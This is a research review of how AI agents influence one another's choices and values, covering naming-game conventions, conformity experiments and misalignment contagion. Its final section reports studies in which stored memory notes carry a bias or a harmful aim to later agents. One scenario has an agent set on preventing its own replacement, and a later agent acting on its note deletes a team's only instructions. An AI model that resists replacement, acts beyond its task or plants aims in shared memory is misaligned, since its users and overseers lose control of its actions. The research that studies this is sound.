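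People usually use several teachers, or ask several models the same question, so that individual mistakes cancel out. This works only if the mistakes are independent. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would mislead unrelated models too. But in a set of 349 models, those with the same developer or base architecture agreed on wrong answers more often than others did. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their developers and architectures differed.

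*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. With a correlation of 0.78, averaging three equally accurate forecasters reduces the variance of their errors by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have put its probability too low.

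Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would be expected to receive no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected would also have had less chance of an interview elsewhere.

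### How alike are different models' answers?

Mistakes on factual questions are weak evidence about values, so researchers have also compared models' answers to questions with no single right answer. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of them, with 50 answers per model to each request. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical texts score 1, and the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

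In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this measure. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found that even pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The scores between different models are therefore only modestly higher than the shared request alone would produce. The effect was stronger within single models, where pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

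It is also unclear whether people's answers would be more varied, since comparing time to a river is an ancient habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small survey of people but suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

Trends over time also depend on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a task of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different developers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang's 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

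In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures of content and style to compare fifteen open models, one from each of five families in each year from 2024 to 2026. The models became more alike in their general subject matter, but not in the details. The distance between different models' answers fell by 10% when the researchers compared whole answers, but rose by 9.6% when they matched answers sentence by sentence, a method that agreed better with people's judgments of meaning. Differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. On most measures, each model also repeated itself more.

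Most of these measures concern wording and ideas. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, came closer to measuring values by turning 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each option expressed a different one of Schwartz's ten values. They counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. The profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 Americans, correlations between individuals ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

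The contrast is probably exaggerated, because each person answered only about 107 questions, so chance affected their profiles more. But the average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. The models resembled a crowd's average more closely than many individuals resembled each other, as one would expect if training pools many people's text and ratings. Another possible explanation is that some values were paired with better advice, since GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote all the options.

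Models that agree this broadly can still differ sharply on narrower questions. In the study of whom to sacrifice, the rankings of two of Google's Gemma models had a correlation of only 0.06.

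## How do groups of agents settle on a convention, and how is it overturned?

The simplest experiments on horizontal transmission between running agents use the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to pick the same word. The game tests conventions rather than values, but it lets researchers measure how fast a convention spreads through a group and how many dissenters are needed to overturn it.

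### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three of Meta's Llama models. A typical group had 24 agents, all running the same model, and the words were single letters. The game repeats these steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees the permitted letters in random order, and a record of its last five meetings that lists its own choice, its partner's choice and the points it scored.
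3. Both agents choose a letter at the same time, without discussing it.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. Each agent adds the result to its record and drops the oldest entry once the record is full.

The instructions describe a game against one partner without mentioning a group, and agents earn no points for group-wide agreement. Even so, groups running each of the four models settled on a single letter out of ten. Three of the models got there by about the fifteenth round, where a round is long enough for each agent to play once or twice on average. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. A group of 200 agents needed about as many rounds as a group of 24.

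In a version with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent that matched its first partner chose the same letter next time in 99.4% of cases, while one that didn't match switched to its partner's letter in 97.3%. Early on, different pairs match on different letters. Once one letter becomes more common, agents meet it more often, so more of them switch to it and fewer switch away, which widens its lead.

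### Influence, memory or resemblance?

The agents might have been repeating something from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up resembled anything in social science. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat the same choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge on one choice.

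Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. If each agent had stuck with its first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised script would also not explain why groups give up an established letter when a minority keeps using another.

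The reply is convincing about the group but does not establish where each agent's strategy comes from. A model could well have learned from human text that repeating a success is worthwhile. In that case, agents acquire the strategy obliquely and only the choice of letter horizontally.

A more serious problem is that copies of one model can agree because they are alike, without influencing one another. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve small open models. Groups formed conventions with ten of the models, whereas human groups in the laboratory always form one. With six models, groups passed the test for a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest the test could detect one. Detailed records survive for five of these six, and in all five the agents matched from the first interaction,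 always on the first name in the list.

All the agents had seen the list in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, the same five models needed 75 to 129 interactions, but the agents still all settled on one name in each run. Evidently they all preferred certain names, as well as names at the top of the list.

Bin Tareaf also ran the classical naming game, a computer model in which agents follow fixed rules. One agent says a word it knows. If its partner also knows the word, both forget all their other words. Otherwise, the partner adds the word to its vocabulary. These agents took a median of 2,076 interactions to agree. Even with shuffled lists, the language models that converged were between two and 28 times faster. This was partly because the agents started out alike, so fast agreement alone is weak evidence of horizontal transmission. Flint Ashery and colleagues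 had shuffled the list for every agent, so this objection applies less to their results.

### A bias that no member has

A group can favour a word even if its members, tested alone, do not. Llama 3.1 agents with no record of past meetings chose M over Q in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Its groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

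Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to the way agents react to mixed experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed twice, and whose latest partner had played M, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. When M and Q were swapped in that history, the agent chose Q in only 45.1%. This difference cannot appear in an agent's first choice, because the agent has no history yet. By the third meeting, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time. From then on, more successes came from M than from Q, which led more agents to repeat M.

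The bias does not depend on post-training. The base version of Llama 3.1 had a similar bias by the second meeting in a test with two random strings, neither of which it initially preferred.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) later used words with more social meaning in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, taking eleven pairs, such as "her" and "his", from a test for stereotypes. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 different records. The researchers therefore measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible record, then used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups.

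With 24 agents, interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that individual agents already had, and sometimes created a new one. For example, single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Models with nearly identical individual preferences could also favour different words in groups. GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his", while Phi-4 and Qwen groups favoured "her".

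Luck matters more in small groups, where a word that happens to do well in the first few meetings can fill most agents' records before any bias has time to act. In a large group, these accidents cancel out and the favoured word wins every time, provided the group can agree at all. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Random drift also matters mainly in small populations.

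A developer who tests a dozen agents could therefore see varied outcomes and conclude that the model has no bias, even though ten thousand of the same agents would always make the same choice. In a few cases, the effect of group size was reversed. Large groups of Llama agents never agreed on "old" or "young", although small ones did.

### Why conventions tip

Once everyone uses the same word, an agent that tries another loses points, so the convention sustains itself. Researchers test its strength by adding committed members, who stick to a different word whatever happens.

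*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) studied how conventions are overturned in groups of people. The researchers recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs earned money when they gave the same name to a picture of a face. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who pushed a new one.

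In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In groups where confederates made up 25–27%, between 72% and 100% of the other members were using it. In one comparison, one more confederate was enough for the new name to succeed.

A simple calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose that a share *c* of the agents is committed to a new word, and that every other agent uses whichever word most of its last five partners used. If a share *x* of all agents currently use the new word, the chance that at least three of five random partners did so is

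*P* = 10*x*³ − 15*x*⁴ + 6*x*⁵

Once every agent has met five new partners, the share using the new word is

*x*′ = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *P*

If 20% of agents use the new word, *P* is about 6%, so agents adopt the word at a rate far below its share of the population. This is conformist transmission, and it helps preserve whatever the majority does. The new word takes over only if more than about 16.5% of agents are committed to it. With 15% committed, it never spreads to more than 6% of the others. With 18% committed, it takes 14 updates to reach half the population and another four to reach nearly everyone. With 25% committed, the whole change takes seven updates.

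Under horizontal transmission, a convention can resist a sizeable minority indefinitely, then collapse within a few rounds of contact once the minority passes the threshold. The simple S-shaped curve does not describe this pattern, because in that curve any trait with an advantage spreads, however few agents start with it.

The threshold rises with memory, because agents that remember more partners are less easily swayed by a run of unusual ones. In the calculation above, the threshold is 11% for agents that remember only three partners. Centola and colleagues found that a memory of about twelve meetings fitted their participants' behaviour, and with that memory their own model gives a threshold of about 24% for large groups. They stress that 25% is not universal.

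### How many committed agents does it take?

Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test with AI agents. They started each group with records that contained only one letter, then made some agents use the other letter in every meeting. The table shows the smallest share of these committed agents that overturned each convention, and how often groups had settled on M without any committed agents.

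| Model | Groups that settled on M | Committed share needed to replace M | Committed share needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 42% | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |

Claude's figures are close to the human figure, while the others range from far below it to far above. In Llama 3.1, the bias towards M was so strong that groups whose members had seen only Q switched to M on their own. The figures for different models are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with a memory of three meetings, and a shorter memory makes a group's convention easier to overturn.

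For seven of the twelve small models, Bin Tareaf could estimate the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention. None of these thresholds fell in the human range of 21–25%. Two models needed 20%, and five needed 30% or 40%. In two others, even 40% was not enough. Bin Tareaf does not extend the result to the leading models.

The share of agents needed to overturn a convention depends as much on the word they promote as on the model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured this threshold in both directions for every pair of eight emotion words. In groups running a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents were enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Another pair was fairly balanced, at 21% and 29%. For a third pair, the group switched from one word to the other without any committed agents, and no number of them could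 reverse the switch. The researchers found similar asymmetries with colours, shapes and letters. They also found that a convention that withstands a direct attempt to replace it can sometimes be replaced in stages, through an intermediate convention.

A single critical mass for "AI agents" is therefore not a meaningful figure. Human groups might also have a higher threshold for some names than for others, but this is unclear because Centola and colleagues did not test each pair of names in both directions.

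In most of these experiments, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) instead placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks, where each could meet only its neighbours. In sparse networks, agreement took up to twelve times as long. The network could also change which word a group chose. Groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always chose "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but 95% of the groups chose "he" when each agent had only four neighbours.

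Passaro and colleagues also found that the critical mass depends on who is connected to whom. For most models, a smaller minority could overturn a convention in a network than in a fully mixed group, so tests on fully mixed groups could make a convention look harder to overturn than it is. Even in fully mixed groups, replacing the favoured word still took a larger minority than replacing its rival in 34 of 44 combinations of model and word pair. For Llama 3.1, the median critical mass was 24% for favoured words and 0.2% for the others.

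The structure of a network can also prevent agreement. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 games with groups of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three neighbours. Groups in more centralised or clustered networks tended to split into camps that used different letters. A longer memory made these camps settle sooner but did not unite them. In decentralised networks, a longer memory made groups settle more slowly. The splits fit the prediction from the theory of horizontal transmission that separate teams can develop their own habits, even if all their members run the same model.

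A threshold also depends on how long researchers wait. For most of their models, Flint Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if it fell within 30 rounds. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple rule-following agents, including a committed minority that moved around the network. In many of their settings, the minority always won eventually, and its size mainly affected how long that took. A convention that survives a short experiment may therefore still fall later, at least if the dissenters keep meeting new neighbours.

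The convention is stored only in the agents' records and disappears if all of them are cleared. But the bias comes from the weights, so a large group that started afresh would usually settle on the same word. This could look like a tradition that had survived, even though no agent had passed it on.

### Would a value tip as easily?

The main limit of these experiments is that agents are rewarded only for making the same choice as others, whichever word that is. An agent that switches from Q to M gives up nothing it cares about. Flint and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only options with equal payoffs, while many real alternatives differ in how much good or harm they do. Using words such as "gay" and "straight" doesn't remove this limit, because the agents use them as labels without judging anyone.

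Judging by their choices, the agents also seem to forecast what their partners will do. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared two explanations of how agents choose. In one, an agent repeats whatever has earned it the most points. In the other, known as fictitious play, it predicts its partner's choice from what partners did recently and tries to match it. Fictitious play described the choices well. An agent that chooses this way is following a convention rather than acting on a value.

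A small change to the game shows how much a value could matter. Suppose that one option is honest and the other is not, and that an agent places a worth of *v* points on being honest. If a share *x* of its partners choose the dishonest option, matching them earns 150*x* − 50 points on average, while staying honest earns 100 − 150*x*, plus *v*. The agent switches only if

*x* > 0.5 + *v*/300

With *v* = 0, this is the ordinary naming game, and three dishonest partners out of five are enough to change the agent's choice. With *v* = 60, it takes four out of five, and the critical mass in the earlier calculation rises from 16.5% to about 40%. If *v* is 150 or more, the agent stays honest even when every partner is dishonest, so no committed group can change its choice.

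Centola and colleagues make a similar point about people, who can be emotionally committed to an established behaviour and so resist change in a way that a game about names does not capture. When they gave the members of their simulated groups a bias towards the old convention, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger, which suggests that a weak attachment gives little protection. The naming game can't measure how strongly AI agents hold to honesty or fairness under pressure. That requires experiments in which agreeing with the group means giving a wrong answer or doing something harmful.

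## Do agents give up their own judgments and values under peer influence?

The naming game rewards agents for matching one another. Conformity experiments remove that reward and test whether an agent still changes its answer after seeing its peers' answers. Most adapt a 1950s study in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer.

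### Evidence, numbers and aims

An agent can change its answer for different reasons. Suppose a purchasing agent prefers a local supplier and its fellow agents prefer a large one. If one of them reports that the local supplier has delivered late twice, the agent has new information. If nine of them name the large supplier without giving a reason, the agent may go along because it is outnumbered. If it works with agents that care only about price, and then starts cutting corners on safety in unrelated jobs, it has adopted their aims. We count only this last case as a change of values, because only a change of aims carries over to other situations.

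The number of peers who agree can also be evidence that they are right. If seven peers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time. If the seven are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Psychologists distinguish following others because they may know better (informational influence) from following them to gain acceptance or avoid conflict (normative influence). Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, separated the two by changing who would see a model's vote. In a meeting to choose a fruit to display in a room, the prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that other members preferred another. Four of the six models followed the others more often in a named ballot than in an anonymous one.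 GPT-5.1 did not, but it followed them more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect its later evaluation.

A named ballot contains no new information about fruit, so the extra votes did not come from learning. They are also poor evidence of a new preference, because a new preference should have shown up in the anonymous ballot too.

### The test for conformist transmission

By the definition in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, a learner is conformist only if it adopts a view held by 70% of its peers more than 70% of the time. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* gives a simple formula for the chance of adopting a view that a share *x* of peers hold:

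*P* = *x*ᶠ / [*x*ᶠ + (1 − *x*)ᶠ]

If *f* = 1, this is random copying. A higher *f* means stronger conformity. The table compares random copying and conformity with a hypothetical learner that favors the view regardless of its peers.

| Share of peers who hold the view | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random copying (*f* = 1) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Conformist copying (*f* = 2) | 6% | 31% | 69% | 94% |
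| Ignores peers but likes the view | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

When 60% of peers hold a view, the learner that ignores its peers looks conformist. To avoid mistaking it for a conformist, researchers have to vary the share of peers who hold the view and repeat the test with the two views swapped.

Biologists disagree about how strongly an S-shaped adoption curve indicates conformity in animals. Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, defend the inference. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* shows that the same curve can appear when individuals copy only a fixed few others, or when they like one option less. Experiments on AI agents largely avoid the first problem because researchers decide which opinions each agent sees.

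De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed agents the opinions of everyone else in their group on an arbitrary choice. The results for nearly all of the ten models fitted the curve

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β(2*x* − 1))]

where β is the "majority force". Near an even split, *P* rises β times as fast as *x*, so a model is conformist there if β is above 1. In groups of 50, the GPT-4 models and the larger Claude 3 models followed the majority strongly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes went slightly against it. For most models, the force weakened as groups grew.

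Asking agents to make an arbitrary choice tests only whether they coordinate. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) extended the method to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as social justice and environmental policy. It added a second number for the model's own leaning, to separate conformity from a preference for one answer.

That leaning may explain why Gemini 1.5 Flash held on to some answers more firmly than others in an earlier study. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) told a model that it had previously answered yes or no to a question, and that some share of its ten peers disagreed. Gemini switched only when more than 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched even when the dissenters were a minority. When the question was about a core value, such as the moral principles behind green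 energy, Gemini kept an assigned "yes" but readily gave up an assigned "no", perhaps because it would have answered "yes" on its own.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. In its fitted equations, the weight on an agent's starting opinion was at most 0.04, while the weight on the model's usual opinion was mostly between 0.17 and 0.37.

### When peers give wrong answers

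Most conformity tests use unanimous peers and measure how often a model abandons its own judgment. They cannot detect conformist transmission, in which the chance of adopting the majority view exceeds the majority's share, because that share is already 100%. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that all the models it tested sometimes conformed. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of reasoning problems with several patterns of interaction between agents. According to Bito and colleagues, it found that models conformed more with longer interaction and larger majorities, and less when they had to reflect on their answers.

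In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed twelve open models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models switched to it in 13.3% of trials, compared with about 32% for people in Asch's experiments. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate fell to 6.7%.

The peers' identity also mattered. When the prompt put the model in "Group Blue", it adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time if the peers were Blue and 4.2% of the time if they were Green. The colours had no bearing on who was likely to be right, so this difference does not come from weighing evidence. Reasoning removed most of the difference. Human conformity falls to about 5.5% when one peer gives the correct answer, but a correct peer from the majority's own group had almost no effect on the models.

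*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) also found that wrong peers were better at misleading a model that had been right than correct peers were at correcting a model that had been wrong.

Newer models also conform, but within limits. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the gap in a sentence 100 times, for example by supplying the word after "surprisingly" in a description of a café's soup. The researchers then offered it two candidate words and two fillers, first without any report of others' choices and then with a report that other participants had all chosen the candidate it had picked less often.

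When the less favoured word was one that models had often used unprompted, they chose it 22 percentage points more often with one such participant and 49 points more often with ten. For words they had never used, the increase with ten participants was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to their favourite and zero if it was distant. Peers could change which acceptable word a model chose but could not make it accept a poor one. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps might move a model further, but they did not test this.

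None of these results shows a lasting change. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, for example, started a new chat for every trial, so nothing could carry over.

### Moral and political positions after discussion

In a discussion, agents also see one another's arguments, and several rounds give them time to converge. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested groups of three models, whose members either debated or reconsidered alone. Among groups that began divided, 94–99% were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% after solitary reflection. The models' shared tendencies therefore explain some of the agreement, but most of it required interaction.

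When groups that began split two to one became unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time. Random copying would have produced that result 67% of the time, so the bias towards the majority was modest. Part of that bias may have been learning, since the majority may have had the better answer more often.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), two or three copies of the same model spent six rounds discussing a moral dilemma, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five, and rated how acceptable the act was. When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, the odds of a higher rating were about 80% greater for groups than for single models. Judgments about harm caused indirectly, such as by flipping a switch, did not change significantly.

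The researchers asked the groups to work towards a shared judgment, which could explain why members agreed, but not why they moved towards accepting harm. The shift did not come from one model's values winning over another's, because all the members were copies of the same model. Six rounds of arguing might have had the same effect on a single model, and a control in which one model worked alone for the same number of rounds could have tested this. The agents wrote a private reflection at the end, but the discussion was still in their context, so the reflection did not test whether the shift would last.

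Discussion doesn't always push opinions in one direction. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tried to reproduce group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way lean further after talking. Across 24 set-ups, the average shift was only −0.09 points on the rating scale, although the direction of the shift varied between set-ups.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) followed characters with assigned values through repeated conversations. Only 1.9% of those played by GPT-4o drifted, even on the stricter scoring. Yet many characters meant to balance survival against self-expression came across as more concerned with survival. The drift score compared a character's first two conversations with its whole history, so it would not have detected a model that played the character wrongly from the start. Peer influence is therefore not always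 the cause when a group's values are distorted.

### Misalignment contagion

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether agents adopt one another's aims. Three agents played five rounds of Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt, games in which selfish or cautious play can leave everyone worse off. In each round they chatted, then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent.

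In some games, all three players had the same default instructions, which described them as competitive game players. In others, a default player faced a benevolent player, also instructed to value others' well-being, and a malicious one, instructed to win by any means, including lying. The default player answered yes-or-no questions about its traits before and after the game.

The table shows the average change, in percentage points, across four antisocial traits: believing that the end justifies the means, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and willingness to manipulate people. The last two columns come from games with mixed players, in which the default player received a reminder at every turn.

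| Model | All default players | Mixed players | Mixed, instructions repeated | Mixed, instructions and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial even among identical default players, so competition accounts for part of the change. The difference between the first two columns is a better measure of contagion. That difference is about 25 points for Llama, 9 for DeepSeek and no more than 2 for the others, so some models show contagion while others show little or none.

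Repeating the original instructions made matters worse. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the instructions leaving out much of a model's usual character, such as its agreeableness. A simpler explanation is that the repetition kept reminding the model that it was a competitive player.

The more successful reminder added statements that the model had strongly endorsed before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness and respect. This reminder did better than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. But the statements came from the same collection as the test questions, so the model may partly have been repeating what it had just read.

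It is unknown whether the change would outlast the game, because the players answered the final questions with the game still in their context, and every game began with fresh agents. Chang and colleagues also leave open whether their reminders alter a model's underlying goals or only its surface strategies.

### What happens on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, can be used to test whether influence lasts beyond one exchange. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared the meaning of up to 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with that of up to 20 it wrote afterwards. The agent's later posts moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. Agents also did not shift towards writing the kind of post that had won them votes.

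*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 of the site's agents for a month, found more influence. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts departed further from their stated personas. They also adopted the customs of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A hostile thread is part of the context of every agent that replies to it, so it can change those replies without changing what the agents post elsewhere. Agents that adopt a community's customs may be changing only their format and style. Li and colleagues' measure mostly captures subject matter and could miss a change in values, since two posts about honesty can count as similar even if one defends lying.

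Human involvement also makes peer influence hard to identify. Li and colleagues attribute an agent's posts mainly to its underlying model or initial prompt, and treat Moltbook as free of human participants. But *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz whose title calls Moltbook a network "Any Human Can Control". If two agents start promoting the same cause, they may have persuaded each other, their owners may have given them similar instructions, or a person may have written the posts. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from public posts alone and would need the agents' prompts and logs.

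### Changed values or a changed situation?

These experiments may show that peers change an agent's values, at least while the exchange remains in its context. They may instead show that the agent's values stay the same and peers change only what it thinks the situation requires, much as a considerate person may bluff ruthlessly at poker because the game calls for it.

Most of the evidence fits the poker reading. Models in Bito's study voted differently depending on who was watching, and competition alone made some of Chang's players more antisocial. Bin Tareaf also found that changing what agents were told, such as by giving them a selfish persona or describing the choices in moral terms, altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changing the format altered it in 8 of 71, and in one of those eight, swapping the order of two actions reduced a model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.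 A shift of 25 points after a game is therefore weak evidence of new values.

Llama's results are the best evidence that a model's values really changed. Its answers to general questions about character changed, and they changed much more after it had met a malicious player. But Llama might have given the same answers if it took the questions to be part of the game.

Clearing the context would not show which kind of effect occurred, because the weights have not changed and both kinds would disappear. Useful tests keep the exchange in context and change something else.

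| Test after the exchange | If the agent's values changed | If only the situation changed |
|---|---|---|
| It votes in secret, with its peers gone | It keeps the new view | It returns to its old view |
| It gets an unrelated job with no rivals | It acts on the new aims | It acts as it did before |
| Acting on the new aim now costs it points | It still does so, up to some price | It stops |
| It works with agents that never met the first group | It promotes the new aim | It does not |

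When an agent lies to its user, the distinction may make little difference to the harm. It matters more for how far the behaviour spreads, since an agent that lies only among ruthless peers is less likely to corrupt an honest team. *ValueFlow* (2026) offers a way to measure this spread by altering the values one agent expresses, then tracing the effect through the agents that read its replies and the agents that read theirs.

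## Do shared memory and messages carry values between agents?

An agent that gives in to its peers normally starts afresh in its next conversation. But if it writes its conclusion into persistent memory, other agents can read it days or months later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that when several agents share a memory, a fact one of them wrote "may act for another".

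### How a stored note acts

Some systems load an agent's whole memory into its context at the start of every session. Others search the memory for entries that resemble the current task and load only those.

Suppose a purchasing agent buys flour for a bakery and writes to a memory that later agents read. If it writes that Hill Farm always delivers on time, a later agent can treat the note as a fact and weigh it against the price. If it writes "Always order from Hill Farm", the later agent has an instruction. If the memory holds only a list of past orders, nearly all from Hill Farm, the later agent may follow it as a precedent, although nobody told it to. The later agent has little evidence for judging any of these records, because it did not see the deliveries and may not know whether the bakery's manager approved the instruction or an earlier agent made it up.

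*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested in a small study whether precedent, in the form of stored answers, can pass a bias from one agent to another. An agent wrote four answers to each of a set of open-ended questions, and a scorer biased towards long answers chose which one to store. Another agent then read some of the stored answers before answering new questions. With an older DeepSeek model, the later agent's answers became longer, even when the biased scorer had chosen only a fifth of the stored answers. A newer DeepSeek model showed no shift, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single run. A bias towards citing authorities did not pass on in any of 15 controlled runs.

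*Always-On Agents* cites this work as evidence that no level of contamination is safe, but that finding applies only to the older model. A preference for long answers is also a matter of style rather than values.

### Leaving an aim for a later agent

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent with a bad aim could pass it on to an agent without one. Each test had two sessions. In the first, the agent's instructions gave it an aim that its user would not endorse. The agent could not yet act on that aim, perhaps because it lacked a tool, but it could write notes to a persistent memory. In the second session, a new agent with ordinary instructions received the notes, an unrelated task, and the means to act on the notes. The aim counted as passed on only if the first agent wrote it down and the second agent carried it out.

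In one of the 20 scenarios, the first agent believes that a folder of documents is dangerous and should be deleted, but it can only read files. The later agent, whose job is to save some changes to the team's code, finds the first agent's note and deletes the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

The researchers used two kinds of instructions for the first agent. One kind stated the agent's aim outright, such as preventing its own replacement. The other described only what the agent cared about, for example by saying it believed its continued operation was essential to its users. They ran each scenario eight times with each of 11 models. The table leaves out Claude Fable 5 because its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios.

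| First agent's instructions | All scenarios | Acts harmful in themselves | Acts wrong in context | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the aim outright | 58% | 48% | 68% | 21% (Claude Opus 5) to 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Describe only values | 18% | 14% | 22% | 4% (Mistral Medium) to 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

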